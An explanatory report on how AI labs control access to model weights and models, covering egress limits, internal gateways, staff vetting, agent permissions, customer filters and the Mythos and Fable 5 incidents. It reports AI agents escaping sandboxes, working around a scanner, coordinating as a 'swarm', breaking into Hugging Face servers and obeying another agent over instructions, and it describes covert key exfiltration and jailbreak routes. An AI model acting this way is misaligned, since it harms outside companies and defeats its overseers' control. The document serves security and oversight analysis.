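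Some valuable files are small. The add-on that adapts an open model to one company's private data may be only 100 MB. By the forum post's calculation, a thief could take it in 2.4 hours at 1 GB of outgoing data a day. A decryption key is even smaller. At 0.030 bits per token, the rate that escaped detection, a 32-byte key fits into about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen answers. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights from a forgotten backup needs only the key. A limit on outgoing data also does not stop an intruder from running the model inside the data centre and sending out only the answers.

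Finally, a network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. The SL5 draft prescribes encrypted drives for large transfers. These would routinely leave the enclave, and their safety would depend on who holds the keys. Greenblatt proposes a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where staff work in groups of five who watch one another and guards search everyone on the way out. Even then, metal detectors might miss a storage device that contains no metal.

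## How should employees and the lab's own AI agents reach internal models?

A cap on outgoing data delays theft of the weights, but written answers are small enough to fit easily within it. A lab's own staff request such answers all day, and these requests need separate controls because employees can use models that no customer has, sometimes in versions without the usual safeguards.

A lab typically uses a new model internally for weeks or months before selling it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, six weeks before announcing it. During this period, employees have a more capable model than anyone outside the lab, and few outsiders have tested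 it.

Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Evaluators need them because a refusal would hide what the model can do. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview helps people with virology, for instance, it gave one group of participants a helpful-only version. An employee who wanted help with a weapon, or an intruder using an employee's account, would look for the same version.

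Delaney and colleagues separate misuse by insiders from harmful actions that a model takes on its own, and examine means, motive and opportunity for each. Access control mainly reduces opportunity, and internal use creates many opportunities. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point to the privileged access that people and AI systems inside a company have, and to the "privileged application" of internal models to valuable work such as automating AI research. Unlike a customer's coding agent, an internal one can damage the code that trains the next model.

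### An internal gateway, step by step

A lab can put one gateway between its staff and all its internal models. Labs publish little about their own gateways, but a sensible one might handle a prompt from the researcher who studies medical answers like this:

1. The gateway reads a signed statement from the login system that identifies the researcher and her device. If an agent sends the prompt, the statement names both the agent and the person it works for.
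2. It looks up her role and her projects. A job title alone is too coarse, since two researchers with the same title may need different models.
3. It checks the exact version of the model she has asked for. The ordinary version and the helpful-only version have separate permissions.
4. She selects an approved purpose, in this case her medical project, and the gateway confirms that the project covers this model.
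5. It attaches only the tools the project needs. Hers needs none, so the model can't run code, search company documents or reach the internet.
6. It logs the prompt, the answer, any use of tools and the permission that allowed them, in a store that she and her team can't edit.
7. It checks the expiry date. Her permission ends after, say, 30 days unless the project's owner renews it.

If she asks for the helpful-only version the next day, the gateway blocks the request at the third step. She then has to persuade the person responsible for that version to grant her access, which might be limited to a week without tools. For the most dangerous versions, a lab could require a second approver, as it does for the weights.

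An employee's stated purpose for using a model is useful even though software can't verify it and an employee who intends misuse will choose a plausible one. A reviewer can compare the purpose with the employee's prompts. For example, three hundred questions about pathogens would stand out in a project on medication leaflets.

The log also needs protection because it contains an unreleased model's answers. For a helpful-only version, these may include material that the public version refuses to write. If the whole company can search the log, employees can read those answers even when the gateway denies them access to the model.

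The gateway also has to be the only way to reach the models. An engineer who can start her own inference server in a research cluster can bypass it, and so can a test program that runs there. OpenAI had a gap of this kind in its monitoring until the summer of 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and hadn't monitored all the other inference and training in which models used tools.

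### Research that needs more than answers

Researchers can answer most questions about a model's behavior through the gateway. Because fine-tuning and interpretability work can't be done that way, Thiergart and colleagues place both inside the weight enclave in their SL5 draft. A lab can still let researchers do this work without giving them the weight file.

| Task | What the researcher needs | How the lab can provide it |
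|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Answers | Through the gateway |
| Measuring a model's confidence | The probabilities of tokens | Through the gateway, for named projects and in limited volume |
| Fine-tuning | Changes to the weights | As a job in the enclave; she submits data and queries the result |
| Interpretability | The model's internal computations | As a signed program in the enclave that sends out summaries |
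| Trying a new training method | Code and training records | On small models outside the enclave |

Fine-tuning deserves more caution than the table suggests, because anyone allowed to fine-tune a model on data they choose can remove its safeguards and in effect make a helpful-only version. The gateway should treat each fine-tuned model as at least as sensitive as the original until someone has tested it.

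Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Recording them produces a lot of data. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each passing on 10,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, would produce 2 MB of activations per token. Half a million tokens would produce 1 TB, the size of the whole model in the earlier egress example. A researcher who wanted to export the raw activations would therefore need an exemption from the egress limit large enough to hide the theft of a model's weights.

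The recordings can also reveal the weights, as in a composition attack, because someone with enough inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication can work out the matrix. Computing the statistics inside the enclave and exporting only those is much safer, but it will frustrate a researcher who doesn't yet know which statistic she wants.

### Five levels of staff sensitivity

The gateway's second step depends on how far the lab trusts the person in the role. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on its access to protected models and security-critical systems. The lowest level is for positions with ordinary corporate access, and the highest is for custodians of the weights.

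| Level | Vetting | Obligations | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-2 | Between SenL-1 and SenL-3 | Same as SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Between SenL-2 and SenL-4 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs | More intensive |
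| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and referees | Also gives notice of travel and acknowledges the two-person rule | More intensive again |
| SenL-5 | Interviews as for SenL-4, with checks repeated every 13 months | Also follows custodians' rules and accepts restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems |

The lab would review each position every year and whenever its duties change. It would rescreen employees who move to a higher level and could suspend access if monitoring found signs of risk. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact criteria for each level to a separate framework document.

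The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US government clearances, but a private company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully consult. According to the draft, such checks may not be enough against the strongest states. Repeating them after 13 months instead of 18 adds little, so most of the difference between the levels comes from interviews, obligations and monitoring. The draft leaves open whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow that much monitoring. The California laws could be a problem for the industry because so many of its offices are in San Francisco.

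The levels apply to people. An agent has no referees to interview.

### Knowledge that leaks in conversation

Even an employee who never touches the weights may know how to build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A rival who learns several years' worth of these improvements from such an employee can skip much of the work.

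An egress limit can't protect a technique that fits on one slide. Colleagues can pass it on over lunch, a stranger can read it from a laptop screen on a train, and an employee may reveal it by accident when answering a question after a conference talk. Participants in the RAND study rated espionage through people, and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

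Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their central principle. A lab divides up its information, people and systems so that few employees know a whole method and few devices hold it. A lab can reasonably choose different security levels for different assets, for example level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. For insights, level 3 adds formal data classification, an insider-threat programme and network segmentation. Levels 4 and 5 can require government-standard vetting and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The framework leaves the lab to decide which insights justify these measures.

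### What employees could see at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees had been warning the company's leaders about its security since before ChatGPT launched. The article, carried by NDTV, relies on five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, a "monorepo", and that anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

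The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred intruders. AI agents can now search that much material, so permissions that seemed tolerable a few years ago now expose more, even if nobody has changed them. This also helps outsiders who take over an employee's account.

Three of the five also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated computers) where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and OpenAI didn't always test the modified versions for security problems.

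OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts may be accurate, since the complaints mostly concern past practice and the reply mostly concerns the present. The unnamed sources may have grievances, and OpenAI has a reputation to protect. Keeping the weights out of the monorepo doesn't resolve the complaint, because someone reading the code could still learn how the company builds its models.

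### The engineer charged in October 2026

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Saudi national who was an OpenAI engineer at the time. Prosecutors charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by Reuters, he used an AI tool meant for employees to search for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was most likely to meet Saudi ministers. The same account says that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

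No court has yet tested these allegations, and his lawyers didn't respond to Reuters. OpenAI says it found a recording device, but that doesn't establish who put it there. In a separate case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in January 2026, after prosecutors accused him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

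If the allegation about the AI tool is true, the tool may have had a weakness that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see in internal coding assistants, which can show users material they aren't permitted to open. Such a tool should search only what the person asking is allowed to read. That wouldn't help if every employee could already read the documents about executives' travel. The lab would then have to restrict those documents or notice that an engineer was asking questions unusual for the job.

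Staff vetting might not have helped either. From SenL-3 upwards, the SL5 draft would require employees to report foreign contacts, but someone secretly working for a foreign contact has a strong reason not to report that contact.

### Whose permissions does an agent have?

An agent working for an employee has to log in under some account. The easiest method is to run it with the employee's session token. The agent can then do everything she can, even if the task requires little of it, and the logs don't show which of them acted. Some companies instead give all their agents one shared account. That keeps her token private, but nobody can tell whose agent did what, and the account gradually ends up with every permission that any agent has ever needed.

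A better design gives each agent an identity of its own, linked to the person who started it. Its permissions for a task are

P(agent) = P(person) ∩ P(task)

where ∩ keeps only what appears in both lists. Suppose the researcher may query two models and read three datasets, and her overnight test needs one of each. The agent gets one model and one dataset. If the task also calls for a dataset that she can't read, the agent can't read it either. When the agent starts a helper, the lab applies the rule again with the agent in the place of the person, so permissions can shrink along the chain but never grow.

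Credentials should be short-lived, and the agent doesn't have to hold them. A small proxy outside its sandbox can add the token to approved requests, so the agent never sees the token and can't copy it or use it for something else.

Shared services are harder to deal with. Two agents with no direct connection can still communicate through any place both can read and write, such as a shared drive, a ticket system or a store of software packages. If a shared service has internet access and a flaw, every agent that can use it may have internet access too. A lab can give each run its own read-only copy of the packages it needs and keep the machine that downloads them out of the agents' reach. This uses more storage and makes adding a new package a nuisance.

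### A model that kept trying

OpenAI learned in 2026 how much its controls had depended on agents giving up. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that can work on one problem for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During an internal test, staff told the model to report its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and published its work after finding a weakness in its sandbox.

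OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it. The model had leaked a compact technique for training models more efficiently, the kind of asset that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about.

Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, so the sandbox had never faced an hour of determined attempts. OpenAI had also relied on approving or blocking single actions, but each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

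OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

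In one of the cases the monitor missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines in its owner's environment without a good reason. It then tried machines that belonged to other employees, but the separation between employees' environments blocked those attempts. The model could still move between machines in its owner's environment, which narrower permissions for the task should have prevented. This is a single anecdote from the company itself, but it supports keeping firm boundaries even where a lab has good monitoring.

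### The shared service behind the Hugging Face incident

A more serious failure came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. Agents running an internal research model caused most of the damage that followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were looking for a way to pass the test when they got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the technical findings, reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained some private data and, within OpenAI, gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers'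 data.

OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone and without the internet. But it let their sandboxes use an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet for them. The agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Agents in supposedly separate test runs could then pool their discoveries. They divided up the work, and some called themselves a "swarm".

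One agent hesitated because its task didn't cover an outside company's systems, then went ahead because it treated another agent's message to proceed as permission. An agent's permission has to come from the gateway or a person, and the systems it uses have to check for that permission themselves. Some agents refused to take part, but a lab's access control can't depend on all of them refusing.

OpenAI also assumed that internal tests needed less supervision than products. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it chose and refined its methods with hindsight.

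One internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The staff who handled an outage of the package service in early July didn't understand what those signs meant, so they repaired the service and the tests resumed. KQED reports that Hugging Face itself detected and shut down the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's tests.

Separate environments keep one employee's agent away from another's machines only if the agent can't control the system that separates them. An agent with administrator access to a cluster can generally enter every environment on it.

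### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says that it removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when unused. It now requires stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and it designed its network controls so that compromising one service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. In August some of this work was still under way, and many tasks involving its upcoming model Astra remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments.

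OpenAI now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it monitors all tool use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The changes to shared services and privileges address the failed assumptions most directly, because an agent with no route to the internet has to find one before there is anything to monitor. Monitors can miss things, and agents that work faster than people can do a lot in half an hour.

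### The cost to research

Restrictions like these slow a lab down. Reuters reports that Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Open discussion also helps labs attract researchers and generate ideas. In a compartmentalized lab, two teams may repeat the same failed experiment, and a safety researcher may be unable to see the training details that explain a model's behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that security conflicts with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because protecting knowledge interferes with more of the working day.

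OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the inference it monitors. It also reports great cost and delay to its frontier research.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has answered that getting safety right is "more important than any company's momentum", in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi. That states a priority but doesn't show that the controls are worth the delay. A more practical reply is that weak controls also delay work. After the July incident, OpenAI suspended much of the work in which models run code in its research clusters. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI attributes the slowdown partly to Astra's hacking abilities, so the incident doesn't account for all of the lost time.

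The objection that security slows a lab down is strongest against the highest levels of protection, where a lab might restrict its researchers' travel and conversations. It is a weak reason to skip basic measures such as reviewing test tools or cancelling old permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the measures at their two lowest levels impose a minimal burden. A lab that skips those saves little time and risks losing its lead to a competitor.

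### What labs have to report about internal use

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use.

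The laws largely let companies decide what goes into their safety plans and reports. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the reports to California are private and need not meet any minimum quality standard. From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their safety plans, but not whether the plans are good.

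In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including to develop other models, and describe their security measures. They also commit to protecting against insider threats, which under the code include sabotage and self-copying by models. Delaney and colleagues note that the underlying AI Act isn't explicit about whether it covers internal use.

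SB 53 requires developers to report only serious incidents. As Goodwin (2025) summarises the law, a critical safety incident includes theft of weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and must state whether internal use was involved.

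The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it did not trigger that law, SB 53. OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about it, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, and to conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face incident, but probably not the GitHub submission, which exposed OpenAI's own work, or an agent that took over only OpenAI's own cluster.

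Company policies fill part of the gap. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, led it to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some internal risks. Delaney and colleagues propose that every lab report how many people have access at each tier, what its internal models are allowed to do, and how it monitors both. Labs would give the details about insiders to regulators in confidence, because a published list of defences could help a dishonest employee. Companies still choose when to disclose incidents below the legal threshold. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub submission at least ten weeks after it happened.

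## How should customers, outside testers and contractors get access?

A lab knows much less about its customers than about its employees, whose laptops it manages and whom it can dismiss. A customer may be a company whose own users write the prompts, and one API key may serve a single program or a million people. The gateway for outsiders makes many of the same checks as an internal one, but with weaker evidence about who is making the request.

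### One request, from account to answer

Suppose a security firm wants to know whether attackers could exploit a flaw in a client's web server. Its program sends the server's code and a question to a lab's API. Labs publish few details of their serving systems, but the request would typically pass through these steps:

| Step | What the system does | What this mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Links the request to a registered customer with payment details | Anonymous misuse |
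| API key | Checks the secret string that the firm's program sends with each request | Strangers using the firm's account |
| Organisation check | Looks up whether the lab has suspended the firm or excludes its country | Use by banned customers |
| Rate limit | Counts recent requests and tokens, and refuses any above a cap | Bulk abuse and overload |
| Model entitlement | Checks whether this project may use this version of the model | Use of restricted models |
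| Input filter | Scans the prompt for dangerous requests | Harmful use |
| Model | Computes an answer, or refuses as its training taught it to | Harmful use |
| Output filter | Scans the answer and returns only what the API permits | Harmful answers and leaks of internal data |

Nearly all of these steps are meant to prevent misuse. The boundary around the inference server protects the weights, because the server accepts and returns text and has no command for downloading the model. Someone who steals the firm's key can run up its bill and read any answers the firm is entitled to, but can't use the key to open the storage system. A good filter doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the server's software and runs commands on the machine that holds the weights.

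Many customers reach a model through a cloud company instead of the lab's own API. Anthropic says in its ASL-3 report that it applies the same live filters and access controls on these cloud platforms, though it reviews conversations afterward somewhat differently on each platform.

### What the filters look for

The filters on Claude Opus 4 are language models, which Anthropic calls classifiers. To build them, the company wrote a "constitution" that sorts requests into prohibited uses, acceptable uses that come close to a threat, and clearly acceptable uses. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the prohibited ones. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Other monitors review conversations afterwards. They are more accurate because they can take longer, but they can't stop an answer the user has already read.

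A prompt that gets around such safeguards is called a jailbreak. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many harmful requests, because someone making a biological weapon would need answers to a long series of questions. A single leaked fact would help them much less. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it has a model write many variations and trains a classifier on them, aiming to do this within days or weeks.

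Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a stricter filter setting for Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. The company deliberately blocks many requests it considers probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter usually reaches harmless material. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

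The security firm would probably see that notice often. A request to find a flaw in a web server looks the same whether the person asking intends to repair it or break in, and the classifier doesn't have access to the firm's contract with its client. Labs have responded by checking some customers in advance and relaxing the filters for them.

### Fewer filters for customers the lab has checked

Anthropic offers exemptions from certain classifiers to organisations it already has a relationship with. It verifies that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. It then keeps monitoring the organisation's use, and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse or work outside the exemption's purpose. The ASL-3 report doesn't define basic security, which matters because anyone who takes over an exempt customer's account gets the exemption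 too.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a larger scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. In April, it added further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained for security tasks. OpenAI reviews each request before enabling access, and may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills, the defensive work they plan and the account they'll use.

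In August the company divided its Daybreak programme for security customers into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Blue as the tier for defensive work and Red as the one for more advanced defence and for offensive tasks. OpenAI now gives the tiers these permissions:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
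| Typical work | Sorting reported flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches | Authorised break-in tests, confirming that a flaw is exploitable |
| General models | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals on supported models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Models specialised for security | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after separate approval |
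| Approval | Review of identity, risk and intended use | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 2% for Blue users and 1.5% under standard safeguards. Blue access therefore mainly makes routine defensive work easier, and a stolen Blue account would be of little use to a thief who wanted help with a serious attack. A Red account would help such a thief a great deal.

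Approval covers only part of a customer's account. According to OpenAI, an administrator at the customer has to enable Daybreak for a particular user or API project, and requests have to come from the approved project. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that leaves out the Daybreak setting gets the standard safeguards. The security firm can therefore reduce refusals for its testing team without also reducing them for its website chatbot, whose API key is more exposed.

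OpenAI further restricted Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's policy on severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). General customers can use Astra with standard safeguards, but at launch only a small group of testers got its full security abilities. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government and companies in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name them and said it would monitor how the model performed in the group before widening access.

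Before the launch, OpenAI said Blue would get access for advanced security work after the testers did. But under its list of permissions, Blue keeps Astra's standard safeguards and only Red has fewer refusals, so OpenAI has either postponed that access or changed the plan.

Many business customers ask for zero data retention, under which the lab doesn't store their prompts and answers. This can conflict with monitoring, because the lab can't go back over a suspicious conversation or notice a pattern that builds up over weeks. With Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and admitted that this had real costs for its business. In September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Automated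 monitoring could catch an obviously dangerous prompt when it is sent, but it would be less useful to an investigator who later wants to know what an account had been doing, unless the system kept the flagged material.

OpenAI faces the same problem. The technology blog Botcrawl reports that the company may limit its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention and for those who use third-party platforms, where it can see less about who is using the model and why.

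### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. The organisations were supposed to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's attempt to reach many defenders by verifying them.

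Outsiders can't tell exactly who qualified because, according to Tech Brew (2026), there is no full public list. The confirmed partners include Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Tech Brew also relays a report that Anthropic left out CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which is odd for a programme meant to help defenders.

Giving forty organisations access can also mean giving many people access. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of employees at these companies probably had access. He thought a leak "was bound to happen". His number is a guess, but a lab that approves a whole company usually has to trust it to decide which employees may use the model.

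### A contractor's login and a guessed address

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They didn't get access through the partner companies. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the report, one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic and had access to some of its systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that this contractor evaluates Anthropic's models. The group guessed Mythos Preview's online location from what it knew of Anthropic's earlier practices, which had leaked when hackers broke into Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training data.

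Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the group had reached the model. Its use of the model is less certain, because the account comes from one unnamed person, who said the group used Mythos Preview regularly but not for hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group asked only for simple things such as websites, to avoid Anthropic's attention, and may also have had access to other Anthropic models.

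Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). None of these accounts alleges that the group copied the weights. However, Anthropic made its statement a day after the story broke, while it was still investigating, so the statement is weaker evidence than the same finding from a completed investigation.

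The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) describes the investigation as open. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its findings or named the vendor since, so outsiders don't know when the access ended or how many prompts the group sent.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the login was genuine, but the system failed at the entitlement step by letting a contractor's account use a model it hadn't been assigned, once someone knew the model's address. Systems should check permissions even when an address is hard to guess. The safety filters couldn't have caught the group either, because a request to build a website is harmless whoever sends it.

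For contractors, a lab should control access at its own gateway instead of relying on the vendor's environment. Each worker needs an individual account with a list of permitted models, and the gateway should refuse everything else, including models whose names the worker isn't supposed to know. Permissions should end when the job does. An alert when an account first queries a model would also have taken little effort here, since presumably few people at the vendor had any reason to use Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

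### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026

Two months later, a government order tested whether Anthropic could separate its users by nationality. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Three days later, the US government issued Anthropic an order under its export-control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

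Anthropic confirms in its post of 30 June that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That is why American customers lost access as well as foreign ones. Foreign customers would have lost it even with a perfect check, because the order was aimed at them. The newsletter Silicon Sands News (2026) is therefore only partly right to claim that the models were offline for eighteen days "because nobody could verify nationality fast enough to comply".

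On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The suspension ended because the government lifted the controls on 30 June, not because of a nationality check. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter, which told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for exporting the models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and the outage lasted about 19 for most users. Fortune (2026) also reports the restoration and cites a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirming that the government had relaxed the controls.

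The government's reason for the order is less well documented. Anthropic says that the letter gave no specific details. It says officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also identified these flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, though it named the models it used. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand, senators complained that the department had used an unusual authority and cited an undisclosed security concern.

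An earlier disagreement concerned who should qualify for access. A report reproduced by the Office of Representative Liccardo says the administration had become concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had granted access to Mythos. A customer may pass a lab's own vetting and still concern the lab's government.

Checking nationality is difficult because an API key belongs to a company's project, and the lab may never learn who is using the key. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but not its user's citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee's use of a controlled model inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". A customer would have to find every internal tool, automated agent and routing system that might pass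 such an employee's prompt to the model.

Around the same time, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it ask for a government-issued ID in some circumstances. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* judged this unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. A passport shows the nationality of one account holder, but not of everyone who uses a company's key. Verifying each end user might be practical for Mythos 5, which has few partner organisations. For Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, it would mean collecting an enormous store of identity documents that would also attract thieves.

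Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's description, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on added ability. An agreed scale would at least have given the company and the government specific criteria to discuss before the models went offline.

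### What outside evaluators need

An ordinary customer account is poorly suited to testing how dangerous a model is. If the filters block 95 of 100 questions about weapons, the tester learns mostly how well the filters work. The tester also can't tell a rare ability from luck if the rate limit stops the test after a few dozen attempts.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out what evaluators might get instead. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine the first two into three levels:

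| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also some internal data, such as token probabilities or activations | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities |
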